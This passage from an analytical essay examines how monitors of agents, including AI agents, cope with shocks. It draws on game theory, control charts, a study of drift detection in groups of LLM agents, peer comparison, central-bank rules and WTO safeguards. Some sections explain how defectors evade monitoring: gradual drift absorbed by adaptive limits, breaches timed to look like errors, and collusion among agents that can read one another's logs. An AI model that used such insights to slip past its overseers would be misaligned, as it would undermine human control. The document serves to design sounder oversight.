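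When the benefit was large enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation, people cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. They kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many followed rules such as punishing only after two defections in a row. A partner who always means to cooperate defects twice in a row by accident in only one pair of rounds out of 64. Successful strategies in these versions were lenient, and many were also forgiving, trying to restore cooperation after a punishment. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one later replication attempt, which succeeded.

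Leniency did not benefit players in every version of the game. When the benefit was only 3 points, too little to sustain cooperation among selfish players, those who always defected earned the most. Cooperation also fell when errors were frequent. In the version with the largest benefit, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% when one choice in 16 went wrong, but only 59% when one in eight did.

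A shock is also harder to handle than the errors in this experiment. The errors were independent of one another, unlike repeated high readings from the same farm in a heatwave. Players also couldn't predict the errors, so they couldn't time a deliberate defection to look like an accident. Anyone who works out that a rule requires two defections in a row can defect every other round and, barring errors, never trigger it.

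### When inspection is cheap

Part of the case for leniency weakens if the monitored parties are AI agents. The records an inquiry needs can be stored as files, which a program can examine without travelling or waiting for a laboratory. If such checks take little time and labour, a shortage of inspectors is no longer a reason to inspect less during a shock. Honest agents may still be under strain, which is a good reason not to penalise unusual behaviour alone. In a heatwave, the reservoir's monitor could let the extra water keep flowing while it checked the soil readings behind every large draw, and penalise only the farms whose soil was wet.

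More frequent inspection also allows milder penalties. Suppose an agent gains 30 from a breach, and inspections catch every guilty agent they examine but also wrongly condemn 1% of the honest ones. The table shows what happens to 980 honest agents at different inspection rates.

| Inspection rate | Penalty at which a breach stops paying | Honest agents wrongly penalised | Total penalties on honest agents |
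|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 1 | 294 |
| 30% | 100 | 3 | 294 |
| 90% | 33 | 9 | 294 |

The total in the last column stays the same because the penalty falls as fast as the number of mistakes rises. Frequent inspection spares honest agents from ruinous penalties, but only more accurate inspection reduces the total. If checks take few resources, the monitor can improve accuracy by examining a suspect again with a different program or asking a person to review the case. With 20 defectors among 1,000 agents, inspecting everyone would produce about 30 cases for a person to review, compared with the 410 unusual readings in the opening example.

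The penalty has to fall on someone who cares about it, usually the operator who profits from the extra water. An operator in difficulty may ask to suspend record-keeping because it takes up staff or computing time, just as firms in 2020 could not always carry out their tests. The monitor should be more reluctant to grant that request than a request for more water, because it can check a farm's soil readings after the heatwave only if the farm kept them.

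## Control charts for groups of AI agents

A monitor that checks every large draw during a heatwave first has to decide how large a draw counts as unusual. Factories have long faced the same question about their products, and they usually answer it with the *control chart*, which the American statistician Walter Shewhart described in a 1931 book. Researchers have recently tried control charts on groups of AI agents, but the charts work poorly under the changes in conditions that matter most here.

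### Three standard deviations

A control chart plots one statistic over time, such as a farm's daily draw of water. The monitor draws the average over a reference period as a centre line and calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how far readings usually fall from that average. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, the convention in the United States is to set limits three standard deviations above and below the centre line, and to look for a cause when a reading falls outside them. If a farm averages 90 cubic metres a day with a standard deviation of 4, its limits are 78 and 102.

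When readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), chance alone puts 0.27% of them outside these limits. A farm with one reading a day would have about one false alarm a year, and fifty farms would have about one a week. NIST calls the accepted risk of false alarms arbitrary, since it depends on how many fruitless searches the managers will tolerate. Lopsided data can make false alarms much more common. For a count that averages 0.8, chance alone puts 0.9% of readings above the upper limit, compared with about 0.1% for a normal distribution.

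Readings inside the limits can also reveal a problem. If 25 readings in a row fall above the centre line and the next five fall below it, something has probably changed even though no reading set off an alarm.

The monitor also has to choose the reference period. A *fixed* chart calculates its limits from an initial period and never changes them. An *adaptive* chart recalculates them at every step from the most recent readings, for instance the last 200.

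### Turning answers into one line

AI agents mostly produce text, which has no obvious average. Helm and colleagues therefore ask every agent the same questions at every time step. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar lists. The monitor can then measure how far apart two agents' answers are, or how far one agent's answers have moved since an earlier step.

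From these distances, a technique known as multidimensional scaling works out a position for each agent at each step, much as one could redraw a map from a table of mileages between towns. The monitor then compares all the agents' positions at one step with all their positions at another, and applies the technique again to the distances between steps. Each step ends up with a single number, and steps at which the group behaved alike have similar numbers. Plotted in order, these numbers trace the group's trajectory, and the limits at step t are:

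μ(t) ± kσ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation of the trajectory over the reference period, and k is usually 3.

The method has two practical drawbacks. First, it calculates the positions for all steps together, so each reading depends partly on later steps. A live monitor would have to fix the positions using an early period, and an agent already misbehaving then would affect what later counted as normal. Second, the chart follows the whole group, so an alarm does not identify the agent responsible. Separate charts for each agent would identify it, but they would produce more false alarms overall, as they do with fifty farms.

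### Five agents and ten changing facts

Helm and colleagues tested their charts on five simulated agents built on GPT-4o-mini, each with its own store of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The other ten were like questions about the weather or a share price, and their answers had a 4% chance of changing at each step. Each agent started with the answers to a different fifth of the questions and received updates only for those. To learn the rest, it picked another agent at each step and asked it five questions, favouring those it had not asked recently.

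In one version, agents kept an answer once they had it. Because they had stopped learning, their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. The group's trajectory settled at one point, which made this group easier to chart. In the other version, agents gave more weight to recent information. They answered the changing questions much more accurately, and the group's trajectory kept moving.

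Helm and colleagues used steps 100 to 300 to set fixed limits for the agents that kept learning. The trajectory later drifted below the centre line and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although every agent was honest. Adaptive limits based on the previous 200 steps moved with the trajectory, which mostly stayed inside them.

The researchers then made one agent defect by having it replace some of its answers with a stock phrase. They simulated 100 runs each with no defection, rapid defection and gradual defection. They used a simple rule instead of a language model because so many runs with a model would have been expensive. Under the rule, an honest agent gave the stored answer if it found one. If it found the stock phrase instead, it passed that on 80% of the time, roughly as often as the real model had. In a comparison, the rule and the model produced almost the same accuracy.

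Rapid defection caused a sharp burst of alarms whether the adaptive limits were set at two, three or five standard deviations. Gradual deviation, which an adaptive baseline can absorb, set off fewer alarms.

### Why a lasting change stops setting off alarms

Even a sudden change stands out for only a limited time. Suppose something permanently raises every reading by δ. At first, the adaptive chart compares the new readings with old ones and may set off alarms. After 200 steps, every reading in the reference period is higher by δ, so the centre line is too, while the standard deviation is unchanged. Each new reading is then as far from the centre line as it would have been without the change, so the chance of an alarm returns exactly to the false alarm rate.

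After 200 steps, a lasting change counts as normal whether it came from honest learning or a permanent breach. Some detectors add up small deviations over time instead of testing each reading alone. They have the same weakness if they take their reference from recent data, and if the reference is fixed, they also add up deviations caused by honest changes.

Helm and colleagues call the result a trade-off between adaptivity and security. *Adaptivity* means that honest responses to a changing environment do not increase false alarms, and *security* means that the monitor detects harmful drift. They prove that their adaptive charts provide only adaptivity and their fixed charts only security. The proofs assume that readings in normal operation are independent and follow one unchanging distribution. They acknowledge that their simulation does not meet this condition, but they expect the results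 to hold under a weaker one.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitor can have both properties against every possible adversary. They also suspect that for any particular pattern of defection, someone could design a monitor that catches it.

The conjecture is most convincing for a monitor that sees only behaviour. In the simulation, a monitor that knew the current answers to all 50 questions could have marked a stock phrase wrong, however long the agent had been using it. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain even if a monitor can read an agent's reasoning or memory. This access would tell the monitor more about the agent, but not necessarily about the state.

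### The limits after a shock

A temporary shock causes a different problem for an adaptive chart. Suppose the last 200 readings had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the upper limit was 3. A shock then raises 20 readings by 5 before conditions return to normal.

With those 20 readings in the reference period, the average is 0.5. The spread between raised and ordinary readings adds 5² × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.25, to the original variance of 1, for a total of 3.25. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.8, so the upper limit is 0.5 + 3 × 1.8, or about 5.9.

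The last column of the table shows the chance that a breach raising a reading by 4 sets off an alarm once conditions are back to normal.

| Raised readings among the last 200 | Average | Standard deviation | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 3% |
| 50 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 8.4 | Almost none |

The raised readings stay in the reference period after the shock, so the upper limit remains at about 5.9 for another 180 readings, or six months if the monitor takes one a day. A short heatwave could therefore cause the reservoir's monitor to miss nearly all moderate breaches until winter.

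The limit also rises while the shock continues. The first raised reading has a 98% chance of setting off an alarm. By the fourteenth, the limit has passed 5, and a raised reading has less than a 50% chance of setting one off. A manager who saw the alarms become less frequent might conclude that the farms had gone back to normal.

If the shock never ends, the chart eventually has 200 raised readings and limits of 2 and 8. A return to the original conditions would then set off an alarm.

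If the monitor has independent evidence of when the shock began and ended, such as weather records for a heatwave, it can repair the chart by leaving the shock's readings out of the reference period. Without such evidence, it can set the limits using the median reading and the typical distance from the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. In the example with 20 raised readings, this would put the upper limit at about 3.6. The chart would then keep its sensitivity after the shock, but honest agents would set off alarms throughout the shock.

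### Detectors that predict what comes next

A monitor can also compare behaviour with a prediction based on the current situation. The preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested detectors of this kind on four simulated robots. For each robot, Hong trained a *world model*, a program that predicts the next observation from the current one and the robot's action. If the predictions suddenly get worse, something has presumably changed.

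In each 1,000-step test, Hong corrupted the robot's readings of its own speed after step 300. Some detectors tracked the average prediction error, some tracked how much the error varied, and others compared the error with the largest errors from the first 300 steps.

The false alarm rate depended heavily on the robot. For two of the four robots, most detectors separated corrupted readings from normal ones well. For a two-legged walker, the detectors gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of tests with almost no corruption, depending on their settings. At a reference level of corruption, the settings that caught more of it also gave more false alarms, and none did meaningfully better than chance. A standard method that accumulates deviations gave false alarms more than 95% of the time. Hong explains that the method assumes steady background noise, while a world model's errors naturally rise and fall.

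At the reservoir, such rates would make most alarms false. Suppose a detector catches all 20 defectors among 1,000 agents. With a false alarm rate of 12%, about 15% of its alarms would be correct. With a rate of 44%, about 4% would be correct, as low as in the opening example's heatwave, even though both false alarm rates are for calm conditions.

A better world model did not solve the problem. Larger models made smaller errors, but the normal variation in their errors shrank as well, so the detectors performed about the same. Nor could the detectors always act in time. At one level of corruption, a one-legged robot fell over within 25 steps on average, before any detector gave an alarm. (That robot was unstable anyway, and fell in about half of the tests with almost no corruption.)

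Hong points out that these detectors show that something has changed, but not what, so even a correct alarm is not proof of defection. In these tests, the sensors were faulty and no agent had defected. A breach, a faulty meter or a heatwave unlike any in the model's training data could each make its predictions worse.

### Comparison with peers

The monitor can often separate a shock from a breach by comparing each agent with others that face the same conditions. Suppose a heatwave makes every farm use an extra 40 cubic metres of water. If the monitor subtracts the average of the other farms' readings from each farm's reading, the increase cancels out without anyone having to measure the heatwave's effect.

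The economic case for comparing agents comes from Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which considers how an employer should reward several agents whose effort it cannot observe. Holmstrom concluded that comparing agents is worthwhile only for the information it yields, and that competition between them has no value in itself. According to Green and Stokey's *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (1983), he also showed that if one shock affects everyone's output, the average output contains all the information about the shock. The employer can therefore base each agent's reward on that agent's output and the average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) applies the same reasoning to company managers. Comparing a firm with others in its industry helps to filter out the manager's good or bad luck.

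Suppose ten farms each normally draw about 90 cubic metres of water a day, with a standard deviation of 4. A heatwave dries their soil equally, and nine farms draw 130 to keep their crops alive. The tenth draws 150, although 130 would be enough. If each farm's chart is based on its own past use, all ten farms are far above the upper limit of 102. If the chart instead compares each farm with the average of the other nine, the tenth is 20 above that average and each of the others is about 2 below it. The standard deviation of this gap is about 4.2, so limits of three standard deviations are 12.6 above and below zero, and only the tenth farm is outside them.

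This method also removes some of the advantage of knowing about a shock early. Green and Stokey studied *tournaments*, in which agents' rewards depend only on how their outputs rank. Agents in their model may receive private signals about a common shock before choosing how hard to work, but the signals make no difference in a tournament because the shock moves every output by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. An agent at the reservoir that starts taking extra water on Wednesday, before Thursday's heatwave, is even easier to catch because its neighbours are still drawing 90.

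The reservoir's monitor should still use the size of the gap rather than the ranking, because some farm will always have the highest draw, even when all are honest.

In calm conditions, comparing an agent with its peers adds noise, because the peers' readings contain random variation of their own. Green and Stokey prove that without a common shock, an employer does better by judging each agent separately. Comparison with nine peers raises the standard deviation only from 4 to 4.2, but comparison with a single peer would raise it to 5.7.

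### Farms that the heat affects differently

The shock cancels out only if it affects every agent equally, as Green and Stokey assume. Let s be the effect of the heatwave on an average farm and b a farm's exposure to it, so that the farm needs bs more water than usual. If the other farms' average exposure is b̄, subtracting their average draw leaves an error of:

(b − b̄)s

The error grows with the shock, so a comparison that works well in a mild week can fail in a severe one. In the table, s is 40 and the other nine farms have an exposure of 1, except in the last row, where all ten farms break the agreement together.

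| Farm | Water it needs | Water it takes | Average of the other nine | Gap | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soil, takes too much | 130 | 150 | 130 | 20 | Yes |
| Sandy soil (exposure 1.5), honest | 150 | 150 | 130 | 20 | Yes |
| Wet soil (exposure 0), takes too much | 90 | 130 | 130 | 0 | No |
| Ordinary soil, all ten take too much | 130 | 150 | 150 | 0 | No |

The honest farm on sandy soil looks exactly like the defector in the first row. The farm on wet soil goes unnoticed because its neighbours' honest response to the heat makes its own draw look ordinary. Comparing farms with their peers therefore stops a defector from using knowledge of the shared weather as cover, but it can still use what it knows about its own soil.

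Wider limits would not help much. Suppose differences in soil add variation with a standard deviation of 15 to the farms' honest draws during the heatwave. If the monitor keeps its limits at 12.6, about 44% of honest farms set off an alarm. If it widens them to about 49 to match the new variation, a farm that takes 20 too much has only about a 4% chance of setting off an alarm.

The monitor does better if it chooses the peers more carefully. It could compare sandy farms only with other sandy farms, or use earlier heatwaves to estimate how much each farm's needs rise. Soil maps and past records predate the shock, so an agent cannot change them to suit its story. But smaller peer groups make the comparison noisier, and if an agent broke the agreement in earlier heatwaves, its records will overstate its needs.

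### Peers that act together

The other main failure, shown in the last row of the table, occurs when all ten farms take 150. Each then matches the average, so none stands out. Partial collusion can also go undetected. If five of the ten farms take 150, each is only 11.1 above the average of the rest, within the limit of 12.6. If six do, the four honest farms set off the alarms instead, because each is 13.3 below the average of the rest.

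Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) warn in their review of the theory, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, that agents are more likely to game rewards based on comparison, much as firms are tempted to collude when competition would otherwise be fierce. Agents can coordinate more easily if they can observe one another's efforts. Repeated dealings also help, because each agent then has a reputation to protect. Farms that share a reservoir for years meet both conditions, and so would agents that can read one another's logs.

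People sometimes hold back for their colleagues' sake without trying to deceive anyone. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* found that the average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates, where pay depended only on the worker's own output, than when pay depended on performance relative to others. The study attributes this to workers partly taking into account that, under relative pay, their extra effort harmed the others. An employer who compared the workers only with one another would not have noticed that they were holding back.

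The herding that worries the Bank of England would also make the comparison fail. If all ten farms use the same model, a mistake about how much water crops need in extreme heat will probably appear at all ten, so none will stand out.

Fleckinger and colleagues find that when agents can cooperate and observe one another, an employer may do better to reward the group's joint performance. At the reservoir, all the farms would be held responsible for their total water use, giving each a reason to watch its neighbours. But total use also rises in a real heatwave, so the monitor again needs to know how much water the farms need in that weather. It could get that from a benchmark calculated from verified conditions, like the one for California's electricity, or from farms on another reservoir with the same weather and soil but different software and no contact with the first group.

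## Central banks and tariff agreements: limits with an exception that must be proved

A country has only one central bank, so when the bank claims that conditions justified its actions, the public can't check the claim by comparing it with peers in the same conditions. Economists have therefore looked for rules that work on a single agent with private information, and they favour rules that leave the agent free up to a limit. If someone can check the agent's claims, the agent may also exceed the limit by proving that it needs to. Trade agreements have included such exceptions since the 1940s, and their record shows that how well the exceptions work depends heavily on who checks the proof and how quickly.

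### A forecast nobody can check

A central bank can create extra money without raising prices if people want to hold more money than usual. Otherwise, the same increase pushes prices up. *Monetary policy games and the role of private information* (Canzoneri, 1985) considers a bank that lets money grow faster than planned and says it foresaw higher demand for money. The public can measure the money but cannot check this claim, because the bank's forecast is private.

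The central bank has a reason to mislead because workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices rise more than they expected, real wages fall and firms produce more. A bank that wants higher output is therefore tempted to promise low inflation and, once wages are fixed, create more inflation than it promised.

Oh and Garfinkel, in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, set out a version of Canzoneri's model in which inflation equals money growth minus the growth in money demand. Let π* be the bank's inflation target and d its forecast of the growth in demand. The policy that is best for everyone is:

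money growth = π* + d

Once wages are fixed, the bank would rather add Δ/(1 + f) to this, where Δ is how far above normal it would like output to be and f is the weight it puts on its inflation target relative to output.

Suppose the inflation target is 2%, the bank would like output to be 2% above normal, and it cares equally about both aims, so f is 1. If it expects money demand to grow by 3%, it should let money grow by 5%. If it lets money grow by 6% instead, inflation will be 3% and output 1% above normal. The bank can hide this by announcing a forecast of 4%. The public can confirm that 6 is the sum of 2 and 4, so the bank appears to have kept its promise. Everyone later learns that money demand grew by only 3%, but an honest forecast could have been wrong by as much.

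Wage-setters understand the temptation and protect themselves by expecting 4% inflation in this example, which is Δ/f above the target. At 4%, a further surprise would harm the bank as much as it helped, so the bank delivers the inflation they expect. Output is no higher than normal, and the country has 4% inflation instead of 2%. An honest bank would gain if it could prove its forecast, just as a farm with a dying crop would.

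### What it costs to punish outcomes

If the public could see the forecast, the bank might keep its promise in order to protect its reputation. Because people can't see the forecast, they can respond only to inflation, much as Green and Porter's firms respond only to the price. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, recounts that Canzoneri applied the same reasoning to central banks. Reputation can still restrain the bank, but the economy must go through occasional periods of high inflation even if the bank never cheats.

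In the example, the model's formulas imply that the bank gains 2 units of whatever it values by adding the extra point of money growth, and loses 4 units for each year in which the public expects 4% inflation. When inflation exceeds a trigger, the public expects 4% for a fixed number of years. The table assumes that errors in honest forecasts have a standard deviation of one percentage point, that the bank either behaves honestly or adds the full point, and that it cares about future years as much as the present one.

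| Trigger | Chance per year that an honest bank sets it off | Chance that a cheating bank does | Years of high inflation needed to deter cheating | Share of years an honest bank spends being punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | 50% | 2 | 24% |
| 4% | 2% | 16% | 5 | 10% |

The higher trigger means the honest bank is punished less often, but each punishment has to last longer. A bank that can also cheat by a fraction of a point is harder to deter, because a small excess hardly changes the chance of crossing the trigger.

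Rogoff doubts that the public could run such a scheme. Many triggers and punishments would work in theory, but the theory does not determine which one people will expect. Unlike the railways of the 1880s, millions of wage-setters have no committee that could choose one.

Parliament could instead order the bank to let money grow by 2% every year, whatever it foresees. Wage-setters would then have nothing to fear, but every change in money demand would affect prices, including those the bank saw coming. Oh and Garfinkel show that the fixed rule is better than leaving the bank free if:

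Δ²/f > (1 + f)σ²

The left side is the loss from the extra inflation, and σ is the standard deviation of the demand changes that the bank can foresee. In the example, the fixed rule is better if σ is below about 1.4 percentage points. A bank with a lot of useful private information should keep its freedom, even though it will misuse some of that freedom.

Oh and Garfinkel also mention a compromise in which money growth must average 2% over several years, so the bank can respond to a shock this year if it makes up the difference later. This reduces the extra inflation without eliminating it. A seasonal allowance at the reservoir would work similarly, since a farm that exaggerated its need in June would have less water left for August.

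### The best limit without verification

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that the best rule for a central bank with private information is a simple cap on inflation. The bank may choose any inflation rate up to the cap but may not exceed it for any reason. Canzoneri had expected the best rule to be complicated.

The reservoir makes the calculation easier to follow. Take the farm from Crawford and Sobel's model again, with needs spread evenly from 0 to 1, squared losses and a bias of 0.2, but let it choose its own amount. If the manager sets a cap of c, farms that need less than c − 0.2 take 0.2 too much, and all the others take c. The manager's average loss is:

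0.04(c − 0.2) + [0.2³ + (1 − c)³]/3

This is smallest when (1 − c)² = 0.04, so the best cap is 0.8. The farms that reach it have needs between 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8, so some get too much and others too little.

The average loss is then 0.029. It would be 0.040 if farms could take whatever they liked, and 0.083 if each had to take 0.5. A manager who set each farm's amount after asking what it needed, but could not check their answers, would lose at least 0.061. Letting farms choose any amount up to a cap therefore makes more use of their private information than asking them to report it.

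The best cap depends on the size of the bias.

| Bias | Best cap | Share of farms that reach it | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

In the last row, every farm takes exactly the cap, so fixing the amount would have the same result. Athey and colleagues find the same pattern for central banks. As the temptation to surprise the public grows, the cap tightens, and eventually the bank has no discretion left.

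A heatwave that makes extra water more valuable therefore calls for a stricter cap relative to what farms need. But farms also need more water in a heatwave, so the cap in cubic metres may still have to rise. Athey and colleagues allow the cap to vary with conditions that everyone can observe, so the manager could publish one limit for ordinary weather and another for days above a certain temperature.

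The best rule contains no punishment for a bank that keeps reaching its cap. Athey and colleagues assume that the bank wants what society wants, apart from the temptation to surprise wage-setters, so anything that made the bank's future worse would make society's future worse by the same amount. They prove that, under their assumptions, the better discipline from punishment is not worth this damage. A farm's agent, by contrast, cares about its own farm, so a manager may be able to punish it without harming the others.

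The result depends on two further conditions. First, the bank must prefer higher inflation when the state is higher, so that its choices reveal something about the state. Second, the distribution of possible states must meet a restriction that many familiar distributions satisfy, including the uniform one in the example. Athey and colleagues construct cases that violate this restriction at a single point, and in those cases the best rule has to take past behaviour into account.

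They also assume that the state in one period doesn't help predict the state in the next. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) drops that assumption for a government that is tempted to overspend. If the government can set its rules permanently, the best ones become too loose after a period of high spending. This deters a government from overstating its needs, even though it looks like a reward for high spending. A government whose needs are really low today will probably have low needs tomorrow, and a loose limit would then let it waste money.

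The threat of a looser limit tomorrow works only on an agent that wants protection from its own future excesses. A farm that always wants more water would welcome the looser limit. Halac and Yared find that a government that rewrites the rules every year should return to a simple limit, adjusted for the most recent shock.

### Proof above the limit

A cap hurts the neediest farms most. In the example, a farm with a need of 1 receives 0.8, which produces a loss of 0.2², or 0.04. If the manager could verify that farm's need using resources worth less than 0.04 in the same units, the check would be worthwhile.

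Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add such checks to the theory. They prove that when checks are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an *escape clause*, a provision that lifts a limit when specified conditions are proved. The agent may act freely up to the threshold. If its need is far enough above the threshold, it can ask for a check and receive exactly what it needs.

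Suppose a check costs 0.01 and the manager leaves the cap at 0.8. Checks are then worthwhile for needs above 0.9, and the average loss falls only from 0.029 to 0.028. The manager gains much more by also lowering the cap. Farms in serious trouble no longer depend on the cap, so the manager can set it to suit the others. The table shows the best combination of cap and checks in the example, with the manager paying for the checks.

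| Cost of a check | Limit without proof | Need above which a farm can ask for a check | Share of farms checked | Average loss, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 or more | 0.80 | No checks | None | 0.029 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.009 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.002 |

The change between the first two rows is sudden because the example is so simple. Each extra farm the manager checks, with the limit lowered to match, means one fewer farm taking 0.2 too much, which avoids a loss of 0.04. If checking a farm costs less than that, the manager does better to keep going until no farm below the limit has any real choice. When extreme needs are rare, as with a bell curve, the best rule can be to check only a small minority of farms and leave the rest free.

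The manager never checks everyone, however cheap the checks are. In the third row, a farm that needs 0.19 has to make do with 0.10 because checking its claim would cost more than the correction is worth. The rule is unfair to that farm.

In this model, a check always reveals the truth and the manager can punish a false claim severely, so nobody makes one. The manager therefore pays for checks that only ever confirm honest claims. Stopping them would save money but soon lead to false claims. Green and Porter's price wars also deterred cheating, but honest firms got nothing from them, unlike an honest farm, which gets its water after a check.

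Halac and Yared give many examples of such rules. Company divisions have budgets but can ask head office for more if they document the project. Many countries limit their deficits but allow exceptions in emergencies. Until 2010, Germany's exception applied to a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which a government could claim in almost any recession. The newer wording requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is outside the government's control and has a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve the exception and a plan for paying back the extra debt.

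The phrase about control stops a government from using a crisis of its own making as an excuse. A reservoir agreement would need a similar condition, or the farms could drain the reservoir and then claim an emergency. The German arrangement has a less independent check. Governments there normally have a majority in parliament, so the people who approve the exception are often allies of those who ask for it.

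### Expensive checks and weak promises

Halac and Yared find that when checks cost more, it can be better to check only requests in the middle of the range. Suppose a farm may take up to 100 cubic metres freely, has to prove its need to take between 100 and 150, but may take 200 without proof. The manager then doesn't have to pay to check the farms in the worst trouble. A farm that needs 130 won't take 200 if that much would flood its field. For this to work, the manager has to set the top amount so high that the farms that receive it get more than they need.

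The arrangement depends on a promise that the manager will later want to break. Once a farm has asked for 200, the manager can infer that the farm needs, say, 170, and will want to reduce the grant. If the farms expect this, those that need 130 will ask for the top amount too. Halac and Yared prove that when the manager cannot keep such promises, any rule that uses checks should take the simpler form, in which farms choose freely among low amounts and must prove their need for high ones.

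The scheme also fails if the agent always wants more, since no amount is too large to attract it. For an agent this biased, the threshold with an escape clause is best whatever a check costs. An AI agent instructed to take as much water as possible would be in this position, even if its owner saw some value in moderation.

Both results concern a manager who might change the amount after seeing a claim, and both assume that the manager makes the promised checks. A manager who would rather skip the checks to save money is a separate problem, which the form of the rule does not solve.

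### Ceilings on tariffs

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to raise the tariff on each product above a ceiling, called a *binding*. A government may charge any tariff up to the ceiling without giving a reason. To exceed the ceiling temporarily, it can use a *safeguard*, but it must investigate and show that imports have seriously injured a domestic industry or are likely to do so. A 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico contained a safeguard clause, and Congress later pressed President Truman to put one in every trade agreement.

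*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models this design. Each government faces pressure from industries that compete with imports, and it knows better than other governments how strong that pressure is. Raising a tariff relieves the pressure but harms foreign exporters. The agreement can set a high tariff ceiling, which lets governments respond freely, or set a low ceiling and require proof from any government that wants to exceed it.

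The better choice depends on how much a tariff harms others. When a tariff makes a large importer buy less, the world price falls and foreign exporters lose, whereas a small importer has little effect on the price. Beshkar and Bond therefore predict lower tariff ceilings and more frequent use of the exception for countries with more power over the price of their imports. They also predict that ceilings will fall when proof becomes easier, for the same reason that the limit fell in the reservoir example.

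WTO data fit the first prediction. Where importers have more power over prices, ceilings are lower on average and governments use safeguards for more products. However, countries with large markets also can offer more in negotiations, expect more in return, and employ more trade lawyers. On the cost of proof, Beshkar and Bond cite a 2008 finding by Kucik and Reinhardt that countries with laws against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) had lower ceilings. This supports the theory if such laws make it easier to prove a case.

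Across 106 WTO members in 2007, governments charged tariffs below the agreed ceiling on 54% of products, but these products made up only 22% of imports by value. Products with tariffs already at the ceiling made up 65%, so for most trade, a government needed an exception to raise a tariff within the rules. Governments rarely sought one through safeguards. Between 1995 and 2010, they opened safeguard cases on 0.4% of products and imposed safeguards on 0.2%. The need for proof may have discouraged weak claims, but governments also had other ways to protect an industry, including anti-dumping laws.

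A government also has to prove something different from the private information in the model. The model's hidden fact is the strength of political pressure, while the WTO requires proof of injury to an industry, which is easier to document and sounds better. Injury and political pressure often go together, but an industry can suffer without having much influence, or have influence in several important states while imports are falling.

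### The American steel tariffs of 2002

About 30 American steel companies filed for bankruptcy in the years around 2000. In June 2001 the administration of President George W. Bush asked the International Trade Commission, an independent American agency, to investigate whether imports were responsible. The commission found that imports had seriously injured, or threatened to seriously injure, American producers of many types of steel. In March 2002 Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30%, to last three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico and many developing countries.

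The European Union and seven other WTO members challenged the tariffs. To justify them under the WTO's rules, the United States had to have shown that:

- imports of each product had increased
- unforeseen developments had caused the increase
- the increase had seriously injured American producers or threatened to
- the imports that caused the injury were the ones that the tariffs covered

A WTO panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld the main findings in November. The commission had pointed to financial crises in Asia and Russia, a strong dollar and strong American demand, but it had not explained how these had increased imports of each product. Imports of flat steel, the largest category, had peaked in 1998 and were falling steeply by early 2001. The commission had also counted Canadian and Mexican steel when it assessed the injury, although that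 steel was exempt from the tariffs.

The Appellate Body judged whether the commission had given an adequate explanation, and did not study the industry itself. The ruling therefore established that the United States had failed to prove its case, but not that the case was false or that the steel companies' troubles were invented.

The European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. He said they had achieved their purpose and that economic circumstances had changed. The tariffs had been in force for more than 20 months, over half the planned period. The WTO requires a government that loses a case to stop the breach, but not to repay what exporters lost in the meantime.

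In Halac and Yared's model, the check comes before the agent exceeds the limit, but here the first independent judgement came 16 months after the tariffs took effect. An American agency did carry out a check of about nine months beforehand, but it applied American law, which did not require a finding of unforeseen developments. The United States later blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which left that body unable to hear cases from December 2019. A government that lost before a panel could then prevent a final ruling by appealing.

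### Taking first and proving later

Agents can gain from false claims when checking is slow and they don't have to give back what they took. Suppose a heatwave lasts ten days and a laboratory takes two weeks to test a farm's soil. If the farm may take extra water while it waits, and failing the test only means it has to stop, it can get ten days of extra water by lying about its need. But if it has to wait for the result, a farm that told the truth loses its crop.

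The manager can avoid both outcomes by granting the water at once and requiring repayment if the claim fails. As with inspections of polluters, the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching a breach must at least equal the gain. If the test catches 80% of false claims, the farm must repay at least 1.25 times what it gained. The length of the delay doesn't matter, because a farm that gains for longer also owes more. But the farm must be able to pay when the result arrives, so the manager may want a deposit. The laboratory also needs soil samples from the days of the heatwave.

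The steel case shows a difficulty with repayment. A claim can fail because it was false or because the evidence was poor, and an honest farm with a broken sensor may be unable to prove its claim. If the manager requires such farms only to return the water they took, a dishonest farm would rather have no records than records that contradict it. To reduce this problem, the manager can list in advance the readings that a claim requires and supply a second sensor to any farm that wants to be able to make claims.

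## Responses declared before the shock: hurricane clauses and rules written by AI agents

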